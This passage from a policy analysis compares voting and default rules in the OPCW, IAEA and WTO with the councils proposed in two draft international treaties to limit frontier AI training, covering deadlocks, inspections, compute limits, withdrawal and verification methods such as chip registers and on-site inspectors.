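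Russia's argument is weaker, since a report that names a culprit does not compel anyone to act. Iran's is harder to answer, because no article expressly gives the Secretariat the task of assigning blame. But the convention's Verification Annex already required investigators to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons used, and the Conference based the new task on that wording. The Conference may also take decisions on any matter within the scope of the convention. It can therefore take a position on a disputed text over a great power's objection, which the Security Council cannot do in the Iran dispute. The drawback is that a majority ruling on its own powers will seldom find them too narrow for what it wants to do.

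Opponents of the decision then tried to block its funding. In October 2018 the Council voted 27 to 5 for the 2019 budget, with eight abstentions, which was one vote short of the number needed to pass it. The Conference passed the budget in November by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. The budget paid for all the organisation's work, so the Council's voting rule had put more than the new investigations at risk.

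The quarrel made agreement harder elsewhere. A review conference that ended the same month could not agree on a final report, so its chair issued one on his own authority. But a year later the parties added the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's control lists by consensus, even though Britain had blamed Russia for using one in Salisbury in 2018.

### What the majority did about Syria

In April 2020 the Secretariat's new investigators found reasonable grounds to believe Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. The Council responded in July with a decision, described by HSToday, which found that Syria must have kept undeclared weapons and gave it 90 days to declare them. The decision passed with 29 votes, one more than it needed.

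Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election and hold office, the first time it had done this to any member (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, and China, Iran and Russia were among those that voted against (Agence Europe, *EU welcomes suspension of Damascus’ voting rights in OPCW*). The suspension was to last until the Director-General reported that Syria had done what the Council asked (HSToday).

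According to the United Nations record, Russia's representative told the Security Council that Western states had violated the convention's norms and its long practice of consensus. This objection is weaker than the one made in 2018. Article XII expressly lets the Conference suspend the rights of a party that ignores the Executive Council's request to correct a breach. Although consensus had been the custom, the treaty does not require it, and the voting rules cover cases where consensus fails.

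The suspension changed little in The Hague, where Syria's representative kept attending meetings without a vote, according to Just Security's *The Eroding Norms Against Chemical Weapons Use*. In November 2023 the Conference went further and called on members to prevent transfers of certain chemicals, equipment and technology to Syria. The Daily Journal gives the vote as 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions. The Conference also urged the Security Council and the General Assembly to act, according to the OPCW (2023).

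The votes look different if abstentions are counted. The table includes the vote on the 2022–23 budget. The Trench's *OPCW*, a specialist's account of the 2021 Conference, gives the tally for that vote.

| Conference vote | For | Against | Abstained | Yes, as a share of yes and no votes | Yes, as a share including abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify perpetrators, June 2018 | 82 | 24 | 26 | 77% | 62% |
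| Budget, November 2018 | 99 | 27 | 18 | 79% | 69% |
| Suspend Syria's rights, April 2021 | 87 | 15 | 34 | 85% | 64% |
| Budget, 2021 | 102 | 12 | 18 | 89% | 77% |
| Restrict transfers, November 2023 | 69 | 10 | 45 | 87% | 56% |

If abstentions had counted, only the two budgets would have reached two-thirds. The rule lets a government that does not want to offend Russia or the West abstain without blocking a decision, which probably explains much of the majority's success. But a decision can also pass with few states committed to carrying it out. That matters little for an investigation by the Secretariat, but a good deal for a restriction on transfers, which national customs officers have to enforce.

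### Syria's hidden weapons

In December 2024 rebels overthrew President Assad, and the new government let the inspectors in. Assad's government had declared 26 sites in 2013, and the OPCW now suspects about 100 more (AP, 2026). By spring 2026 inspectors had visited 20 of the suspected sites and collected 19 samples and some 6,000 documents, and the new authorities had handed over more than 50,000 pages (OPCW, 2026). In May the organisation announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. On 9 July the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, adopting a draft that 67 states sponsored (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, 2026).

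The findings and the suspension did not make Assad give up his weapons, and the sites were opened because his opponents won a war. The Council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" in OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025).

But when they did, the organisation still had trained inspectors and a long list of questions that Syria had never answered, and its teams were visiting suspected sites within about three months. Majority voting only partly explains this. The Secretariat had been querying Syria's declaration since 2014 and didn't need a contested vote to do so, but it did need a budget, and in 2018 it got one only because the Conference could outvote the objectors.

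### Lost seats and unpaid bills

Russia has remained in the convention, but it lost its Council seat in 2023, when it received 65 of the 66 votes it needed. It has failed to regain the seat every year since. On 24 November 2026 it got 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

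Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that military allies would now hold over a third of the Council's seats (TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026)). If the allies vote together, they can block a proposal, because fourteen members are enough to deny it the 28 votes it needs. No single state can do this alone. The allies won their seats in open elections, so Russia has no strong case that the result was improper. But a great power that cannot win a seat has less to lose by leaving.

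The more immediate threat to the organisation came from the United States, which had been on the winning side. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference on 23 November 2026 that about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, had not arrived and that operational work would pause from 1 December. Most of the missing money was owed by the United States. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), a Reuters report, cites Greg Koblentz, an American weapons expert, as saying that by October the country had paid a fifth of the €17 million it owed for 2026. The organisation had already used up an €8 million reserve. The pause affects deployments to Syria, where inspectors were preparing to destroy the munitions they had found.

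A majority can adopt a budget but cannot make members pay for it. Under the treaty, a state that doesn't pay loses its vote, but it can pay nothing for almost two years before that happens. A state that contributes about a fifth of the income can therefore stop much of the work by not paying, without casting a vote. The effect on the inspectors is the same whether or not the state intends it.

### The nuclear agency's Board and Iran

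The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, mainly the states with the most advanced nuclear technology, so in practice the great powers always have seats. The agency's full membership elects the other 22. Most decisions need only a simple majority of those voting, but the budget needs two-thirds.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its duty to account for nuclear material, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. The finding concerned Iran's failure over several years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites began the next day.

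The IAEA's statute provides that the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. The Board put off reporting Iran three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. China, Russia and Niger voted against.

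Neither vote got inspectors back into the bombed sites, which include Iran's three enrichment plants. The agency does not know how much of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent survives. Before the attacks, Iran had enough of it for ten weapons if it were enriched further. The Board can decide that Iran must open a site, but inspectors cannot enter without Iran's permission. After the September vote, Iran's representative, Reza Najafi, said his country would cooperate "only to the extent that circumstances and safety permit", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

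Iran's reason deserves some weight. Najafi argued that the continuing war made it unsafe to prepare and hand over information about the damaged sites, according to *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* (2026), an analysis by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. A government may well fear that an exact inventory would help an attacker choose the next target, and one of the states that bombed the sites sits on the Board. But Iran still had a duty to account for its uranium after the bombing. If an attacked state could suspend inspections for as long as it wished, nobody could check what that state did with its nuclear material.

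The war also makes it hard to tell whether the votes themselves reduced the agency's access, but earlier events suggest that they can. In June 2022, three years before the attacks, the Board criticised Iran by 30 votes to 2, and Iran responded by removing 27 of the agency's cameras. In November 2025, after another critical vote, Iran renounced the inspections agreement it had signed in Cairo. The Board could avoid such reactions by not voting, but then any state could prevent criticism by threatening to remove cameras.

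The case went to the Security Council because the Board's penalties are mild. The Board can cut off technical aid and ask for the return of supplied material, and the full membership can suspend a state's rights. Only the Security Council can order every state to impose sanctions. But China and Russia can veto such an order, and the day after the referral they opposed an attempt to revive the Iran sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

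The same route led to sanctions once before. In February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with China and Russia in favour, and in December the Council imposed sanctions through resolution 1737. The difference in 2026 was the attitude of those two permanent members.

Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told AFP that the new referral was "an exercise in futility". He is probably right about sanctions, but the referral gives the Council a reason to discuss Iran whether or not resolution 2231 expired in October 2025.

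### The World Trade Organization's empty court

Any member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can block appointments to its appeals court, the Appellate Body, because they require consensus. The court has seven seats, and three judges hear each case. The United States blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016 and every appointment from 2017. It argued that the court had gone beyond its mandate and ignored its deadlines. In December 2019 the court was left with fewer than three judges and could hear no new appeals.

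The damage spread because of another default rule. A first-instance panel's ruling takes effect unless every WTO member rejects it, but not while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can now avoid a binding ruling by appealing to a court with no judges, which leaves the case undecided indefinitely. The trade rules have stayed valid, and most trade has continued under them.

In 2020 the European Union, China and other members agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators instead. They relied on an existing arbitration clause, so they did not need American consent. More than fifty WTO members now take part, counting the EU's member states. The arbitrators decided their first case, a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen chips, in December 2022. The United States has not joined. Like the eleven states that monitor sanctions on North Korea, the participants kept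 the work going among themselves but could not extend it to the state that had caused the problem.

Some trade lawyers argued that WTO members could have filled the empty seats on the Appellate Body by a vote, since the organization's founding agreement allows voting when consensus fails. That argument is doubtful because the rules on dispute settlement specifically require consensus. Governments did not try a vote, perhaps because they saw little use in a court that the United States would have refused to obey.

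### Whether majority voting keeps an agreement going

One state, acting alone, ended the joint investigation in Syria, and another disabled the WTO's court. In the OPCW, Russia had the support of China, Iran and some twenty other states but could not stop the investigations or the budget. On this comparison, a majority rule makes it easier to keep administering an agreement when a powerful member objects.

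But governments accepted majority decisions in the OPCW and the IAEA partly because neither body can impose an embargo or send troops. If the OPCW's Conference could have ordered sanctions on Russia, Russia would probably have demanded a veto or stayed out. Majority rule has worked in councils with limited authority over great powers, which is a reason for caution about the AI councils that drafters have modelled on them.

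The OPCW's majority has also acted mostly against Syria, a great power's ally, rather than against a great power itself. In its decision of June 2018, the Conference condemned Syria by name but condemned the Salisbury attack without naming Russia, which Britain had publicly accused. One explanation is that international investigators had reported on Syria's responsibility, whereas in the Salisbury case the OPCW had only confirmed which poison was used. A harder test came in 2024, when the United States accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops. No country is known to have demanded a challenge inspection in Russia, even though stopping one would take 31 votes in a Council where Russia no longer sits. The accusers may have thought an inspection unlikely to find much, or expected Russia to keep the inspectors out.

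A state that loses too often can also leave. After the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance in 1993, North Korea left the agency in 1994, expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. North Korea was poor and had few allies, so a great power would probably find leaving easier. A majority therefore has to judge before each vote how much the losing state will tolerate, and both agencies may seek consensus as much for this reason as out of courtesy.

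## How the councils proposed for AI treaties would act in a deadlock

No council governs frontier AI yet, so there is no record of how one behaves when its members disagree. The United States and China have a loose arrangement to talk, and private researchers have drafted treaties with very different councils. The clauses in these drafts show which outcome would hold if governments failed to agree, though not what the governments would do.

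### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In September 2026 President Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House. The American account announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". According to Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), the White House also said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's new term for it. The Chinese account, quoted in War on the Rocks (2026), said the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI".

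The different names may be harmless, but they could cause a dispute. "Superintelligence" usually means an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, but Trump uses it to mean AI in general. If an ordinary American AI agent broke into a Chinese company's network, an official could deny that any "SI incident" had occurred. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to report.

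After Trump and Xi met again in China in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether "involved" means that a person approves each strike or only that a person switches the system on. The similar 2024 understanding, on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, does have a published wording.

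War on the Rocks classifies the US–China dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other. They have no verification or enforcement, and because they involve no votes, they cannot deadlock. But either side can stop taking part, as Russia did in 2023 when it announced it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European arrangement of the same type. If the US–China talks fail, both countries will by default go on training whatever AI systems they like.

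Current US policy is far from accepting a council with authority over American AI companies. According to VOA, Trump said in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

### Two drafts with the same limits and different councils

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. The book's website carries *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian organisation to which Yudkowsky and Soares belong, published a second draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation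 of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps most of the first draft's limits but proposes a different council.

Both drafts measure the training of an AI model by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. They ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Developers must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance, while smaller runs are unrestricted. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared, monitored facility. The main ban is strict enough to cover DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Because the two drafts set such similar limits, it is fairly easy to see what difference the council makes.

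*Article III* of the book's treaty creates an agency with a conference of all parties, a technical secretariat and an Executive Council of 15. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten are elected for two-year terms. Each council member has one vote and none has a veto. A majority decides most matters, but choosing or dismissing the agency's director takes a two-thirds majority.

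The drafters took these procedures from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They guaranteed seats to the five permanent members because they think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have failed without them as central partners. They also assumed that many governments had already recognised the danger and wanted a treaty. In the annotations, they concede that a central agency needs more trust between the parties, and that some may fear its most powerful members would control it.

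The MIRI agreement's Executive Council initially consists of only the United States and China. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which employs the experts. Scher and colleagues explain that no agreement could work without these two countries because they are the main AI powers, and that a small council can change the rules faster. The two governments may add other members, but each new member would also have a veto.

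Scher and colleagues point out that consensus also makes it hard to weaken the limits in response to a passing political mood. The drawback is that the limits are equally hard to tighten.

### The default outcomes

| Decision | Book's treaty: what it takes | If there is no decision | MIRI agreement: what it takes | If there is no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New limit | Majority of council members present and voting | Old limit stays | No objection from the United States or China | Old limit stays |
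| Keeping an emergency limit after 30 days | Same majority | Emergency limit lapses | Approval by both | Emergency limit lapses |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Review by the agency | Run may begin after 30 days, unless the agency extends its review | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Run may not begin |
| Challenge inspection | Majority of the council | No inspection | Approval by both | No inspection |
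| Director | Two-thirds of the council | Post stays empty | Approval by both | Post stays empty |
| Budget | Adoption by the conference of all parties | No new budget | Approval by both | No new budget |

Under the book's treaty, no single member can deadlock the council. If all 15 members vote, eight can pass a new limit over the objections of all five permanent members. But the council needs ten members present, so six can block it by staying away. A rule allowing a second meeting with fewer members would solve this problem.

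The text of the book's treaty and its annotations differ on how to count the majority for a new limit. The text requires a majority of members "present and voting", so if only ten attend and all of them vote, six votes are enough. The annotations describe a majority of all council members, which is eight. The chemical weapons votes show that how a body treats abstentions can decide whether a contested measure passes.

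The MIRI agreement has a similar flaw. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes to the limits, and changes without consensus fail. Under Article XIV, the technical body "may change" such details, subject to the veto. Both articles block a change if a member objects, but if the council fails to meet, the change waits under Article III and takes effect under Article XIV.

The director's power to set emergency limits is the part of both drafts most vulnerable to a blocked appointment. When delay would pose a security risk, the director may tighten a limit immediately for 30 days without asking the council. Neither draft names anyone who may use this power while the post is empty. A state that expects to dislike emergency limits could therefore block the appointment of a director, as the United States blocked the appointment of judges at the WTO. Under the MIRI agreement, one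 member could do this alone. Letting a deputy act until the council agrees on a successor would remove most of the incentive to block an appointment.

The drafts differ most on approving training runs. Under *Article IV* of the book's treaty, a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. But the agency can extend its review any number of times, and a government that considers the delay excessive can only appeal to the director or the council. The MIRI agreement requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, whichever party wants to train the model. Either government can therefore stop a French or Indian run, and its inspectors do not have to give a reason.

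The MIRI agreement protects the owner of a training run better once the run has started. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause. But each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the agreement doesn't exempt pause orders. So if Chinese inspectors approved an American run and the technical body ordered a pause a month later, the United States could veto the pause. The drafters could fix this by making a pause order stand until both members vote to lift it.

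Neither draft provides for the old budget to continue if a new one isn't adopted. The book's treaty spreads the cost over all parties, while under the MIRI agreement only council members pay. Unpaid contributions, mostly American, halted much of the OPCW's work. The MIRI agreement would have only two payers, so one of them withholding its share could do even more damage.

### Whether an accused member can block its own inspection

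Challenge inspections matter most at undeclared sites, because the parties to both drafts accept continuous monitoring at declared ones. If the United States suspected that there was a hidden data centre in western China and asked to inspect it, the council would need consensus, because Article X of the MIRI agreement requires it for every challenge inspection. This would hold even if answering an accusation counted as reactive and so fell outside Article III, which requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the council.

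Neither article requires the accused state to abstain, so China could block the inspection by voting against it, and the United States could do the same if it were accused. Under the disputes procedure in Article XI, an accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, but only the council can then find a violation, and the accused may vote on that too.

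Under the book's treaty, an accused permanent member has only one vote out of 15, so a majority can order an inspection against its will. But under *Article X*, the inspected state must approve the inspectors, and the MIRI agreement has the same rule. Both drafts provide for lists of approved inspectors but leave open whether a government can reject inspectors after an accusation. If it approves the list in advance and cannot remove names later, the rule does little harm, but if it can reject each team as it arrives, it effectively has a veto.

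Both drafts cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for their inspections, but they reverse its default, which lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The convention also excludes the accuser and the accused from that vote. In a council of two, that rule would leave nobody to vote, so every request would succeed. The draft by Scher and colleagues already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, and that cap could protect an accused state from harassment better than a veto does.

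In the proposal by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China each run their own verification with satellites and intelligence services, so they do not rely on the council alone. The technical body also has to pass everything it learns to both countries. An accuser whose request fails therefore still has some evidence. It also learns that the other side refused, although a government might refuse because the building contains military secrets unrelated to AI.

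### Acting without the council

Under Article XII of both drafts, a party may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence or is about to. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They are a last resort, and the acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It does not need the council's permission, so a deadlock over an inspection could end with one nuclear power bombing another's data centre.

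Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves with or without a self-defense clause, and that an explicit clause deters cheating and limits abuse. Whether it limits abuse depends on the council, which reviews every action afterwards. In the book's treaty, a majority of the council could condemn an action, but in the MIRI agreement, the state that carried out a strike could veto a finding that the strike was disproportionate.

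Ending an action is also difficult. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, once the other side has verifiably given up or destroyed its equipment, or once the acting state decides that the threat has passed. If the technical body issues the certificate, a council member carrying out the strikes can veto it. Cyprus had a similar problem in 1974, when no outside body could decide that Turkey's right to intervene had ended. The law is no clearer now, because both drafts rely on a right to pre-emptive self-defence that many governments reject.

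### A frozen limit gets weaker

If a council deadlocks over an arms embargo, the embargo stays as strict as before. But a limit on computing power becomes less strict over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. An unchanged limit therefore allows increasingly capable models.

If training becomes *r* times as efficient each year, a given amount of computing after *t* years does the work of *r*ᵗ times as much at the start. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of 3, taken from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). In that paper, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Their 95 per cent range was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly rates between about 5.3 and 1.8. The table also includes a rate of 6, slightly above that range. The Iran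 dispute had lasted roughly 14 months by December 2026.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁴ operations are worth after 30 days | After 14 months | Limit that would have kept pace over 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.05 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 1.09 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 1.16 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ |

On these figures, a month of deadlock would do little harm, but 14 months would do a lot. At the middle rate, a legal training run would by then be equivalent to more than the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model the treaty would have banned at the start.

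The limit on chips weakens in the same way. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster that may escape monitoring, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After 14 months of progress at the middle rate, that cluster could get the same result in less than seven months, and at the high rate in about three.

These rates are for a world without a treaty. Both drafts restrict research into more efficient training, so progress should slow if governments enforce that ban. But progress can also jump suddenly, which an average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. If somebody made a comparable discovery the day after an emergency limit lapsed, the limit would immediately be far too high.

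The MIRI agreement also limits the damage from a deadlock by restricting training runs above 10²² operations. These runs may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve each one. If the council deadlocks over a new limit, either country can still refuse the other's runs one by one. The existing limit then matters mainly for runs below 10²² operations and for secret runs. The book's treaty has no such list in its article on training, so it depends more on keeping the limit up to date.

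A treaty could also lower the limit automatically, by about 9 per cent a month if the expected rate is 3, unless the council votes to stop. This would be a reverse veto in favour of caution, with the usual fault that a single member could keep the limit falling after the research ban had made further cuts unnecessary. Requiring a vote before the limit could fall below a yearly floor would reduce this risk. Still, a schedule based on a rough estimate is probably better than a fixed limit that everybody knows will become outdated.

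### Who decides when the limits end

A deadlock can also keep limits in place after they have served their purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. They leave the exact conditions open. Their rules would require both governments to agree to lift the limits, so either could keep them in place indefinitely.

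Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None of them defines conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how one dissatisfied state can leave.

Finke compares several ways to decide whether AI has become safe enough. A council of experts could make the judgment, but governments might disagree with the experts about how to weigh, say, unemployment against the danger of rogue AI, and would resent being overruled. The experts could instead check whether researchers had solved a fixed list of technical problems, as mathematicians do with prize problems. This would leave the experts less discretion, but governments would have to choose the right problems in advance.

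A fixed term is easier to verify. The agreement runs for a set number of years, and the parties then vote on whether to extend it. Finke warns that companies expecting it to lapse would use the time to prepare for a burst of development, and that lobbyists would focus on the renewal. If an extension needs consensus, a single government can also end the limits by refusing to agree.

Finke recommends combining a fixed period with a new organisation, founded at the start, that specifies the conditions for safe development when the period ends. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Founding the organisation early gives its experts years to work before anyone needs their answer, which is an advantage over appointing them during a dispute. But governments would still have to decide at the start, say in 2027, what rules would apply in 2035 if the organisation could not reach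 a conclusion.

### Leaving the agreement

Both drafts last indefinitely and let a party leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Under Article XV of the book's treaty, the departing state must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips during those months. After that, it can still be targeted by Protective Actions. The MIRI agreement has the same terms.

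A small country might comply, but a great power that leaves because it fears for its survival is very unlikely to start by destroying the technology it wants to use. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions. The clause still has some value, since a state that gives notice but keeps its chips has openly broken the agreement and given the others time to respond.

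Finke recommends only four months' notice, in case a member state discovers that an outsider has acquired enough chips to match the leaders and begun building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so with a longer notice period the outsider could catch up before the member state was free to respond. About 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites have notice periods of four months or less.

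The proposed four months' notice protects a departing state from an outsider, while the proposed 12 months' notice protects the remaining parties from the departing state. The departing state seems the greater danger while the United States and China have most of the hardware, because either could begin a banned run in existing data centres. A treaty could require 12 months' notice but shorten it to four if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building. It would then also need a default for that confirmation, because the council could deadlock over it as well.

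### More members, and the case against each voting rule

Finke assumes a broader membership than the MIRI agreement's initial council, consisting of all 32 NATO members plus China. Requiring consensus would give each of the 33 governments a veto. Under majority rule, China could lose every vote by 32 to 1. A double majority would suit this group better. Each decision would need the consent of China, the United States and a majority of NATO members. This would give the United States and China the same vetoes as in the MIRI agreement, but let the other governments block what those two had agreed.

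Another approach relies on technical bodies. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose that a network of national AI safety institutes oversee audits of large models and have authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. Experts might agree more easily than diplomats, but the institutes belong to governments. If two institutes interpret the same test results differently, the outcome again depends on whether development may continue while they disagree.

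The strongest objection to the book's majority rule is that the United States and China would not sign the treaty. The OPCW and the IAEA can outvote great powers, but neither can do them much harm. The book's council could demand that a country give up its AI hardware, call for sanctions on it and recommend military action against it. Eight elected members with no frontier AI companies could pass such a decision over the opposition of the five permanent members. The drafters could reply that governments convinced of a real risk of extinction would accept this. That may be true, but governments are unlikely to become convinced at the same time, and whether every country the treaty needs joins depends on the least worried of them.

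The obvious objection to the MIRI agreement is that it fails in a dispute between its two main parties, but the agreement is easier to defend on this point than it first appears. Majority voting would not help, because in a council of two a majority is the same as consensus. American and Soviet arms treaties also left each side to verify the other's conduct and, in the end, to withdraw if it was dissatisfied. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles worked this way for three decades, until the United States accused Russia of cheating and left in 2019. The drafters could still change what happens by default when the council deadlocks, above all for inspections and pause orders.

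The other parties have a separate complaint, which is that amendments take effect for everyone once the two council members agree. They may make suggestions, attend a review conference every three years, or leave and lose their chips. The Netherlands would have reason to ask for more, because its company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Scher and colleagues expect states with such leverage to bargain for a council seat.

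### Referral to the Security Council

Both drafts treat the United Nations as a further resort. According to the book's notes to *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, its council could take its recommendations to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Article XII of both drafts lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps that should normally come before a Protective Action.

A referral to the Security Council would be most useful against a country outside the treaty. Neither AI council could bind such a country, but the Security Council can order every UN member to stop selling it chips. If the United States and China agreed on such an order, it would need seven more votes and no veto from France, Russia or the United Kingdom. The sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017 show that such agreement is possible.

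A referral to the Security Council would fail against the United States or China, because each has a veto there. The book's treaty removes the veto from its own council, so eight members could find that China had broken the rules, but a referral would then let China veto any sanctions. Under the MIRI agreement, the accused would probably have vetoed the complaint before it could be referred.

Referral to the UN Security Council is also slow. The IAEA's Board took almost 15 months after its finding against Iran to make the referral, while the AI drafts set deadlines of hours or days. After a veto, the accuser could claim to have tried the peaceful steps in Article XII, and would find it easier to argue that only force was left.

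## Which kinds of AI verification can continue without a council decision

Verification means finding out whether a party complies with an agreement. Judging the findings is a separate job, and a deadlocked council stops only the judging, at least at first. Suppose cameras in an American data centre show workers removing 300 AI chips. The United States says the chips were faulty, and China says they went to a secret site. Even if the council cannot agree, China still has the recording and can act on it.

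The cameras keep recording only if somebody pays for them and the United States leaves them plugged in. A verification method can depend on a vote, a shared budget, council-appointed staff, or the continued consent of the inspected state (the host).

| Method | Council vote | Shared budget or appointed staff | Host's continued consent | What a dissenting great power can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
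| A state's own satellites and intelligence | No | No | No | Almost nothing, though it can hide its work better |
| Tracking AI chips | Only to change which chips count | For a common register | Yes, for chips on its territory | Its own reports and access to its chip factories |
| Resident inspectors from rival states | No, if the treaty grants access | No | Yes | All access to its own sites |
| Records of what chips compute | No, if the treaty requires them | For a shared place to check them | Yes | Its records and the sensors behind them |
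| Interviews and whistleblowers | No | Very little | For interviews only | Interviews, but not every leak |
| Inspections by an international secretariat | Often | Yes | Yes | Access, its share of the money and sometimes appointments |

### Satellites, spies and chip registers

A cluster of 100,000 H100 processors draws about 130 megawatts, so its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that within a year states could be using satellites to look for new data centres and chip factories. But satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI, and some 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that such methods show a country's investments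 in broad terms but don't reliably show what its computers are doing.

Governments can still do some verification through spies and intercepted messages without a council decision. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper not yet formally peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. They also suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has an interest in catching the other. That works less well if the two prefer to overlook each other's breaches. Other governments also have trouble checking a secret source, so an accusation based on one may persuade only the accuser's allies.

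Chips are easier to track than data centres. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Owners would register each chip and its location, and inspectors would count random samples. The register could be ready within a year, but millions of chips are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally.

A state that stops reporting cannot erase the records of a foreign company that sold it chips, but it can conceal chips it makes itself. Old records also become outdated quickly. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped half a million H100s in 2023 and between 1.5 and 2 million in 2024. A register that was complete at the end of 2023 but not updated afterward would have missed most of the world's H100s a year later.

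Chips could also report their location by answering signals from several servers, since the delay in each answer reveals the chip's distance from that server. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to take two to four years to develop. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself, because another machine can then answer in its place.

### Inside the data centre

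The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at first gives inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, because the technology for checking them remotely is not ready. This has a precedent in the American inspectors who lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia from 1988 to 2009 and checked what came out of its gate. They worked for their own government, so no international body had to hire or pay them.

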